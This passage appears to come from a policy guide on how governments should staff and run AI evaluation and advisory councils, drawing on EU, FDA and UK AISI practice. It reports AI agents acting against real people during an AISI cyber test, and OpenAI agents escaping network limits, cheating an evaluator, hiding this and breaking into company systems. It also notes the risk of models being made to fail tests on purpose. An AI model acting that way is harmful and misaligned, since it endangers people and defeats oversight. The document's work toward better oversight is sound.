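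The Panel has no vote on enforcement but has already contributed to it. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, it supplied questions for the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. When the Panel first met in person on 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed, they were still defining their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

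#### The Advisory Forum

The Forum represents both commercial and non-commercial interests. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, its membership must balance the two, and must also balance smaller firms against larger ones. The European Commission reports that it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five European agencies and standards bodies also have permanent seats.

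On 16 November 2026 the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One is a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and represents the non-commercial members. The other is the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics.

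Keeping the Forum separate from the Panel lets companies argue their case openly without casting doubt on the Panel's scientific advice. The government needs to hear what only the companies know about their products. But if a company's employee sat on the Panel, readers could not tell whether a reassuring sentence came from the evidence or from the company.

| Body | Members | Who fills the seats | Term | Who leads it |
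|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council of the Office of Technology Assessment | 12 | The office's board chose ten; two agency heads sat by right | Four years, staggered | A chair whom the council chose |
| EU AI Board | 27 | Each member state sends one | Three years, renewable once | A member state's representative |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 | The Commission, after an open call | Two years, renewable | A chair whom the Panel recommends and the Commission appoints |
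| EU Advisory Forum | 174, plus five permanent members | The Commission, after applications | Two years, renewable | Two elected co-chairs |

### The European Group on Ethics

Members of a part-time council rarely have time to collect evidence themselves, and if they do collect it, they may look hardest for evidence that supports the view they already hold. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, deals with this by having someone else collect the evidence.

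The group's latest advice on AI is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement with the Commission's chief scientific advisers. It appeared on 16 November 2026 and recommends letting low-risk uses of AI spread faster, while requiring stronger tests and human oversight for uses that are hard to reverse.

The group usually starts work at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. Its secretariat, which also deals with policymakers, then works out what the advice needs to cover. SAEGE, a separate support body, gathers the knowledge and analyses the ethical arguments before the group weighs the material and drafts its recommendations. SAEGE also publishes work under its own name, including a first survey of emerging issues in October 2026.

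Whoever gathers the evidence also decides what the group doesn't see, so if SAEGE left out a field of research, the group might never notice. The council can protect itself by asking for missing evidence before it starts drafting. Publishing the evidence review separately from the advice also helps, because outsiders can then tell which of the two they disagree with.

In an AI evaluation body, the assessment staff already do much of SAEGE's job, but their tests don't show how quickly hospitals install security fixes. A council would benefit from one or two researchers of its own who can find out such things and do not report to the head of testing.

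### Choosing members and setting terms

A founder can choose members based on the questions the council will have to answer. For the flaw-finding model, these include whether the test resembles real attacks, how defenders would use the model, and what a delay would cost. The founder might therefore appoint a researcher who studies criminal hackers, someone who has run security for a hospital, a statistician who can criticise the tests, and an economist. Four famous AI researchers would probably have little to add about hospitals.

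An open call brings in people the minister has never met, and published criteria make it harder for the minister to give seats to friends. An open call also takes time, as the EU's experience shows. The Commission kept a reserve list of qualified candidates who did not get a seat, so it can replace a member without running another call. A new body could quickly appoint a few members for one year while it runs an open call.

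In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside groups that advise the president or a federal agency. It would normally cover a council of outside experts that the Commerce Department set up to advise CAISSI. The Act has these main requirements:

- The agency must file a charter before the committee meets, and the committee normally ends after two years unless the agency renews it.
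- The membership must be fairly balanced in its points of view, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may influence the advice inappropriately.
- A federal official must approve each meeting and its agenda, and must attend.
- The agency must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make the committee's papers available.
- The committee may only advise, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise.

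An agency can close all or part of a meeting for reasons listed in law, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. A council on frontier AI would need this exception often, because its members would discuss model weaknesses that anybody could exploit. It could still use open sessions to explain how it judges tests, and discuss the results for a particular model in private.

Staggered terms preserve a council's memory and prevent a minister from replacing all its members at once. If 12 members each serve four years and three leave every year, there are always nine who remember the previous round of advice. All 60 members of the EU's Panel started together, so their terms will also end together in 2028. The Commission can renew some of them, but members who hope for renewal may hesitate to criticise the institution that decides on it. A longer, non-renewable term would remove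 that worry.

Britain's AI Council shows how easily an advisory body can disappear when its members' terms expire. The government set it up in 2019 to advise on AI policy, with terms of up to three years. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The official announcement on 7 July said that the members' terms were ending and that the science department would create a "wider group" of experts, Carter reports in *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*. The minister thanked the members and did not suggest that they had failed.

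In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for the council to be abolished. They wrote that official advisers had failed to notice the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They wanted more advice from large technology companies instead.

The council closed when it did because its members' terms were expiring, but the government could have appointed new members. In March it had already said it would review the council's role. It was also putting £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models, which later became UK AISI. It is unclear from the public record whether the criticism affected the decision. The council advised on a wide range of policy and had no test results to interpret, so ministers could let it lapse without leaving an obvious gap. A council tied to a regular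 series of tests would be harder to do without.

### Paid ties to AI companies

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for the companies that build it, and some are still paid by them. The EU doesn't allow members of the Panel, during their terms, to be employees of any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interests, their own or a close relative's, that others could reasonably see as a problem, and update the declaration when things change. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

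The ban leaves gaps that only the declarations can cover. It doesn't apply to shares in an AI company, which are neither a job nor a contract. It also applies only during a member's term, so it doesn't stop a company from hiring her the day after she leaves. Experts at private testing firms are a harder case, because they may have no personal contract with an AI company while their employer earns most of its income from several of them.

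Under American law, council members who serve as temporary government employees may not take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless the agency decides it needs them enough to grant a waiver. The rule does not cover members who openly represent an industry or a campaign group. The agency should therefore tell readers which members serve as independent experts and which serve as representatives.

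In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter studied the votes of almost 1,400 members of the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review voted for the drug about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. The study cannot prove that money caused the difference, since companies may hire experts who already like their products.

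If AI experts behave in the same way, a person who advises only one developer is a greater worry than somebody who has consulted for five. The second person may still be biased, because five developers may share an interest in avoiding regulation. The first person should recuse themselves from questions about one company's model, and both should recuse themselves from questions about rules for the whole industry.

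A founder could apply four rules:

1. No member may hold a job, a paid contract or shares in a company whose models the body tests.
2. Members declare what their employers earn from such companies, as well as their own income and their relatives' interests.
3. Somebody outside the council decides whether a declared interest is serious enough to exclude a member from a topic, and publishes the decision.
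4. For a year after leaving, no member may work for a company whose model the council advised on.

The EU's AI Board already uses something like the third rule for the experts it invites. A declared interest doesn't automatically count as a conflict, and the Board considers its type and size before deciding. The fourth rule will put off some younger researchers who expect to work in industry. A government could lose fewer of them by paying members properly and keeping the waiting period short.

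### Whether the council should vote on its advice

The FDA's advisory committees offer the best test because they have voted publicly for decades on questions that resemble those about AI. After a day of evidence, members vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes its own decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration usually decides the same way its advisory committees vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. It granted a drug's first approval in 142 of the 147 cases where a committee supported it, and in 20 of the 60 where a committee opposed it.

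Zhang, Schwartz and Ross reached a different result in an earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019). They looked at 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases, it was more cautious than its advisers. Timing may explain part of the difference between the studies. If a committee supports a drug and the agency rejects it, then approves it two years later with new data, a study of the first decision would count a disagreement that a study of the eventual outcome would miss.

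Neither study shows that the votes improved the decisions, since the agency's staff and the committee see the same evidence and would often agree anyway. A vote does make it visible when the agency departs from the committee's advice. In November 2020 a committee voted on whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug in June 2021, and three committee members resigned in protest.

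The same case shows that a committee can vote clearly on a question that turns out not to decide the outcome. The agency approved the drug through a faster route, based on its effect on protein deposits in the brain, and had not asked the committee to vote on that route.

The FDA has since reconsidered how it uses its committees. In June 2024 it held a public session on them that covered voting, among other topics. People who want fewer votes argue that a yes-or-no question hides the experts' reasons, that reporters and investors look only at the count, and that the result depends heavily on the question's wording. Supporters of voting reply that it makes every expert take a position in public, which a summary by the chair does not. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs altogether, according to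 KFF Health News. He thought they took a lot of work and were no longer needed.

The objection is right that a vote can hide members' reasons. Suppose the minister asks a council of 12 whether the chance of a £2 billion attack would be below 5% if defenders got the flaw-finding model first. Nine members say yes because they think the chance is 2%. Three say no because they know of a criminal group that could steal the model from a defender, and they put the chance at 14%. If the minister sees only the vote, the result will sound reassuring and he or she won't learn about the criminal group.

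| Who is right | Chance of an attack | Expected loss | Gain from earlier repairs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine | 2% | £40m | £250m | +£210m |
| The three | 14% | £280m | £250m | −£30m |

The minister can learn from a 9 to 3 vote which side is larger, but not how far apart the two sides are or whether the criminal group exists, and she needs to know both of those things.

A council can keep the useful part of a vote without this drawback. Each member writes down an estimate for each factual question, with a reason, before the discussion, and all members do so again simultaneously afterward. The FDA has required simultaneous voting on its advisory committees since 2007, because members who voted later could follow those who voted earlier. The council then publishes the spread of estimates, with the reasons for the highest and the lowest.

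The council should not vote on what the minister ought to do. A vote of 9 to 3 for holding back a model would put pressure on her to follow the majority, and it would mix the experts' estimates with their personal views on acceptable risk. Members who want to recommend an action can still do so in writing and give their reasons.

### Recording dissent

Consensus, like a vote, can hide disagreement. To get everyone to agree, a chair may weaken a sentence until it means almost nothing. A member who fears a disaster and one who expects no harm could both accept "The model may pose some additional risk," but the sentence would be useless to a minister.

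When the EU's AI Board adopts a document in writing, a member who doesn't reply by the deadline counts as agreeing. This prevents one busy government from blocking everyone else, but a Board that appears united may include members who never read the text. A council should list members who did not reply separately from those who agreed.

The Board handles disagreement better in its meetings. Members can make statements before a vote, and the final text must take account of them. The minutes must reflect the discussion on each point. The rules for the Scientific Panel require the secretariat to publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, but do not list minority views among the items to publish. The Panel could add them through its own rules of procedure.

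A useful dissent is short and concerns a particular claim. It should give the sentence the member disputes, the reason, the evidence that would change the member's mind, and how the objection would change the options. In the example above, the three members might write that a named criminal group has stolen software from two of the proposed defenders since January, that a security check of those two firms, which the minister could order the same afternoon, would settle the matter, and that leaving the firms out of the early release would remove most of their concern.

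Members should be able to dissent with or without giving their names. An expert who depends on government grants, or who hopes to be hired by an AI company, may keep quiet if every objection must be signed. The chair can publish an unsigned objection if the council has checked the facts in it. Where the evidence is secret, the council can publish the number of members who disagreed and give the minister the full text of the objection.

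## Staffing the assessments and reporting test results

An advisory council can judge a test result only if the assessment staff explain how they got it. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. To use that figure, a minister also needs to know how long the model had, what tools it could use, whether anyone was defending the network, and how much the score might change if the staff repeated the test.

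### The skills the staff need

Machine learning engineers try to get the best performance out of a model. They write the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again after an error. A poor scaffold can make a model seem less capable than it is. Cybersecurity specialists build the networks the model attacks, and can tell a real break-in from a shortcut that exists only in the test. Biologists judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and design harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones.

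Statisticians work out how many attempts a test needs and how far to trust the score. A small team can easily forget to hire one, because tests still produce scores without a statistician. Policy analysts turn a minister's worry into a question that can be tested, and later check that the written finding addresses it. The first ten hires at a body that starts with cyber tests might be four engineers, three security specialists, a statistician, a policy analyst and a biologist to prepare the next area of work.

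No team of that size can cover every threat. UK AISI draws on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for knowledge of real attackers.

### How UK AISI recruited its staff

The British civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition, which is slow. AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt a post from competition if the needs of the service justify it. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit.

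UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024, and the two bodies tried out "Class Approvals". Each approval let the institute hire a small number of people for one type of role, as long as candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments and raised the limit on hires as the institute's reporting improved. It also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above.

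The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, which also announced an office in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than private companies.

People hired this way may not be able to stay long. Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025) reproduces a minister's written answer saying that experts can be hired without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need. A body that filled most of its posts this way in one spring could therefore lose much of its team at about the same time. It should open permanent posts well before then and let current staff compete for them.

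### What outside firms can do

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that UK AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review the design. UK AISI also worked with the company Grey Swan on an exercise in which people attacked AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. Contractors could also recruit volunteers for a study or provide a laboratory. A new body doesn't have to pay anyone to write basic testing software, because UK AISI's Inspect is free.

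The evaluation body's own employees, not contractors, should agree on the question, deal with the developer, and decide what the results mean. A contractor that also sells services to the developer may be as lenient as an auditor the developer pays. If a contractor both designs the test and writes the finding, the government may have nobody who can spot a mistake in either.

### From the question to the finding

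Suppose the minister asks the staff whether the model from earlier, which is very good at finding flaws in software, is dangerous. No test can answer that, so they agree with her on two narrower questions: could a person with little hacking skill use the model to take over a network like a small hospital's, and would that person do better than with free tools? They also agree on a date and on the score that would make her consider a delay, so that nobody can quietly move the threshold after seeing the result. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, sets a similar goal of defining in advance which results count as crossing a threshold.

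Next the staff obtain the model, which in Britain depends on a voluntary agreement. They need the version the company plans to release and another that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also need to be able to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. AISI recommends regular talks with the developer's own testers, who know how to get good results from the model. It also asks for guarantees that the company will not log the tests, since a developer that saw the tasks could prepare its next model for them. Inside the institute, each company and pre-release test has a code name, and only named staff can see the details.

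The staff then choose between three kinds of test:

- **Automated tests** give the model many tasks and score the answers by computer. They are quick and cover many topics, but they don't show how people would really use the model.
- **Expert probing** lets specialists question the model and follow up anything odd. It goes deeper, but the experts usually try each scenario only once.
- **A human uplift study** measures uplift directly, using volunteers. It comes closest to answering the minister's question and takes the longest.

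UK AISI's early plan was to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, AISI would spend one to two weeks on tests with more manual work. If the worry remained, it would move on to several weeks of full expert probing and perhaps an uplift study. This approach saves a lot of effort on harmless models. However, if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody will start the slower ones, which AISI listed as an open problem.

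The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, suggests choosing a test based on what the staff already know. If the new model scores consistently below one that proved safe to release, comparing scores may be enough. If experts think one difficult step stops most attackers, the staff can test whether the model helps with that step. If they can't identify such a step, they need to simulate the whole attack. The flaw-finding model is stronger than its predecessors, so comparing scores won't be enough. The staff would build a copy of a small hospital's network, and as soon as the model broke into it, they would begin recruiting volunteers for an uplift study.

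Before the model arrives, the staff preregister their tests by writing down their methods, their scoring rules and a draft of the report. UK AISI does this so that tests can start immediately and reviewers have time to object. Preregistration also makes it harder for staff to run 20 tests and report only the most dramatic results. Staff adjust the scaffold on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because adjusting it on the scored tasks would make the model look better than it is.

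The tests themselves can do harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, although their task didn't call for it. Staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the later Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

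Before staff write the finding, reviewers who didn't run the tests should read the logs, compare a sample of the automated scores with a human expert's, and look for faults in the set-up. In Zero Energy, a router error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge. A reader who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the models had broken into those machines.

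### How the test conditions change the result

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes, the model can use on a test, and this limit can lower its score. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest hacking tasks in one set. Without the limit, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. UK AISI keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed too often for staff to measure a trend. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but the results understate what a determined attacker could do with one of them.

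McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how token limits affect scores on seven sets of tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On a set of software repair tasks, almost doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure how good they could get.

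A model may also do better if it can try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised scores by about 9 points when the model got no feedback, and by about 25 when it was told whether each answer was right. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the task. A hacker finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, but somebody following bad laboratory advice may not discover the mistake for weeks. A model that can run programs and search the web may also succeed where the same model without those tools would fail.

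Testing a model with its safeguards off shows staff what it could do for somebody who got past them, while testing with the safeguards on shows what it would do for an ordinary customer. The minister needs both results because the difference between them shows how much the public's safety depends on the safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the British science department, said that UK AISI's testers had once taken minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but took several hours with a later model. Every system they tested still had some way around its safeguards.

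### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Each model starts with access to the network, instructions to attack it and up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The doubled completion rate does not necessarily mean that the model became twice as good in a month.

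| Model | Attempts finished | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Imagine that the April version has a fixed chance *p* of finishing each attempt and that the attempts don't affect one another. The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which 3 or more successes in 10 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

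$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving this gives *p* = 6.7%. The upper end is 65.2%, the value at which 3 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives a range of 26.2% to 87.8% for the newer version. Both results fit any true rate between about 26% and 65%, so the two versions could be equally good.

There can be a real difference between two results even when their intervals overlap, so the staff should also compare the results directly. Together, the two versions finished 9 of 20 attempts. If the versions were equally good, those nine successes would still split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

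These runs don't show that the versions are equal either. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely for each version should now think there is about a 90% chance that the newer one is better. Someone who expected two versions of the same model to perform similarly would be less sure. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the staff would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

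The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Together the two tests make an improvement likely, but they provide little evidence of how large it is.

### What the simulation leaves out

The network in The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, recommends that cyber tests include active defenders.

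Zero Energy, whose results UK AISI published on 1 December 2026, is more realistic. It has stronger security controls and no route that the designers left open on purpose, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in 12 of 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With only 12 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 74% to 100%.

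According to Help Net Security, the network still lacked a security team to respond to an attack, cloud services and real users, though its machines had automatic protection. The staff had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. They did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result doesn't answer the minister's question about people with little hacking skill.

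Some of these gaps make the test easier than a real attack, but a simulation can also be harder. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test's lack of defenders is therefore little reassurance for a hospital with old computers and no security staff at night.

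### Why a failed attempt proves little

The April version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a test that involves attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. A minister might have concluded from the failure that the model could not attack such equipment, but a newer version finished the whole attack within weeks.

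A model may also fail because its safeguards made it refuse. UK AISI has raised the possibility that someone could manipulate a future system into failing particular tests. Models can also fail by chance. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. When a model fails all ten runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to 31%. That range includes a 25% success rate, which would be good enough for a gang that can try repeatedly.

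A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when staff have given the model plenty of tokens and good tools, run many attempts, and found in the logs that it keeps failing at the same step for a reason the experts understand. Even then, the finding applies only to that version of the model with those tools.

### A finding in four parts

Staff can report all this on one page if they keep what they saw separate from what they think it means. The form below has a row for the observation, the inference, the staff's confidence and the evidence that would change their view. UK AISI's staff could have filled it in like this in May 2026:

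| Part | Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack |
|---|---|
| What we observed | The April version finished 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 7% to 65%) and a newer version finished 6 of 10 (26% to 88%). Each attempt had up to 100 million tokens. The model started with access to the network, and nobody defended it. |
| What we infer | Both versions can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once they have access. The newer version is probably better at this. We don't know whether either could beat an active security team. |
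| How confident we are | Almost certain of the first point, because each version finished all 32 steps several times. About 85% sure of the second, because the newer version also finished a second network that the April version could not. |
| What would change our view | A fault in the network that let the model skip steps would weaken the first point. Similar success rates over 50 more attempts with each version would make us doubt the second. A test against live defenders would help to settle whether either version could beat them. |

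A full form would also record whether the safeguards were on. The 85% is a judgement that combines the two tests, so a council member can call it too high without disputing the number of successes. The last row shows what the minister would learn from more testing, so that she can decide whether it is worth waiting for.

The form doesn't recommend whether to release the model or estimate the harm it would do. Staff should be careful about predicting harm, as an argument from sceptics reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* shows. The sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. They can accept every number in the first row and still doubt that the capability will lead to disaster.

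Staff should update the form when new evidence arrives. After the Zero Energy result, they could report that newer models can defeat strong security controls in a simulation, but they would still have no evidence of how the models perform against an active security team.

### The gaps UK AISI described in October 2026

Most of the tests described so far examine a model shortly before or after its release. On 12 October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. Risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. A test in the week before release would come too late to prevent harm by an agent that had escaped its controls during training. The institute's own August incident shows that a test can also cause this kind of harm.

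UK AISI wants to work with developers and others on better technical practices, which could later become formal standards, but it is not trying to make them compulsory. The incident guide that CAISI wrote with the NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices for when AI agents get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and telling the government.

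When risks arise earlier, an evaluation body has to run more tests. UK AISI suggested in its first year that evaluators might test a model at several points during its development and again after major changes, and the two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a finding can go out of date. The body in the earlier budget example, which needed 11 staff to assess 12 models a year, would need about 33 to assess each model three times.

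## Writing a briefing for decision makers

A briefing should summarize the staff's findings so that a minister can learn in a few minutes what has changed since she last looked at the subject, how sure the experts are, and whether she needs to decide anything now. Staff who have spent weeks on a test may be so keen to explain it that they forget to mention the decision. For example, if they report that a model broke into a network but leave out that hospitals will cut their staffing for the holidays in ten days, the minister may put the briefing aside until January.

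Sometimes the decision maker can wait, and the briefing should then specify until when. Waiting is also risky, because by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### Spoken briefings, public notes and classified memos

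A spoken briefing is the quickest kind. When the UN panel's co-chairs presented their first report to the press in the summer of 2026, one joined by video from an airport, according to a United Nations transcript. A minister can also ask questions, which often reveal what she has misunderstood. But people in the room may remember the answers differently.

A short public note takes longer, but hospitals, legislators and rival experts can read it and point out mistakes. Staff have to leave out anything that would help an attacker.

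A classified memo can include sensitive details, such as the software flaw a model used or the name of a criminal group that has tried to buy access to the model. But few people have permission to read the memo, so an error may go unnoticed. If staff also write a public note, they should express the same confidence in both. Writing "may" in the note and "almost certainly" in the memo would mislead readers without a clearance.

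### The notes of Britain's parliamentary science office

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised the British Parliament since 1989. In 2012 it had only a director, six full-time staff and about 20 visiting fellows a year, yet it produced 20 to 30 briefings and reports annually. w4mp, a website for people who work for MPs, advertised one of the fellowships to PhD students in *Research from POST*.

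The office's best-known product is the POSTnote, a four-page summary of a policy issue. According to w4mp's *Have you looked at POST's publications recently?*, the authors read the research and interview people from universities, industry, government and charities, and outside experts then review the draft. They often write a note before the issue becomes a political priority, so that members of Parliament don't have to learn the basics during a crisis.

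POST also seeks contributors publicly. In 2020 its board approved four new notes, including one on AI and healthcare. Bournemouth University (2020) passed on the office's request to its researchers for experts who could offer insights, suggest literature or review the drafts. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* explains that reviewers come from government departments, universities, businesses and campaign groups. But under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of the office decide what goes in, so a reviewer from an AI company can correct a fact but cannot veto a sentence.

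This process suits subjects that change slowly. POST doesn't normally update a note after publication. That would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where a finding can go out of date within weeks, as the one on Claude Mythos Preview did. An evaluation body that copies the four-page format should print a review date on every note.

POST also has a faster product, the Rapid Evidence Assessment, for which it works with university researchers and searches academic databases (POST, *What we do*). Such a search would find almost nothing about a model released last week, so a briefing on a new model has to rely mainly on the staff's own tests.

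### The updates to the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI. The first edition came out in January 2025. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two of its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, soon concluded that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Their paper *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced the first "Key Update", a shorter document published between editions. A second followed on 25 November 2025 and covered only technical safeguards and risk management.

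Governments have a say in the International AI Safety Report but do not control it. For the second full edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that more than 100 experts contributed and that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Advisers on the report's *Second Key Update* (2025) gave only technical feedback.

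An evaluation body could publish one long document a year on what frontier models can do and how its tests work. Each briefing could then cover only what had changed, and ministers who wanted the background could find it in the annual document.

### The UN panel's July report and September brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a report of almost 60 pages on 1 July. On 21 September it released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief about a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

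| | July report | September brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The benefits, risks and effects of AI in seven areas | One incident, and what it suggests about losing control of AI agents |
| Evidence | Existing research, with 386 references | Disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research group METR, and wider research |
| Time | Three months, including a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings | Less than three months after the incident ended |
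| Later versions | Updates during the year | An unedited first version, with corrected versions to follow at the same address |

The July report came out during the incident, so governments needed the shorter format to learn how the panel assessed it. The panel could publish quickly because the UN does not review or approve its findings.

Speed led to a small error. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), prints almost the same sentence from a panel member twice in one quotation. A newspaper copied both sentences, and a wrong number would have spread just as easily.

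The brief makes clear that something researchers had long warned about had now happened outside a laboratory: agents had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel was careful to separate what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It gave no date for a decision, which is reasonable for a document addressed to every government. An evaluation body knows its own minister's calendar, so its briefing should include a date.

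Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so a minister who reads similar warnings in the panel's brief and the International AI Safety Report should not treat them as fully independent.

### Why these bodies don't recommend policies

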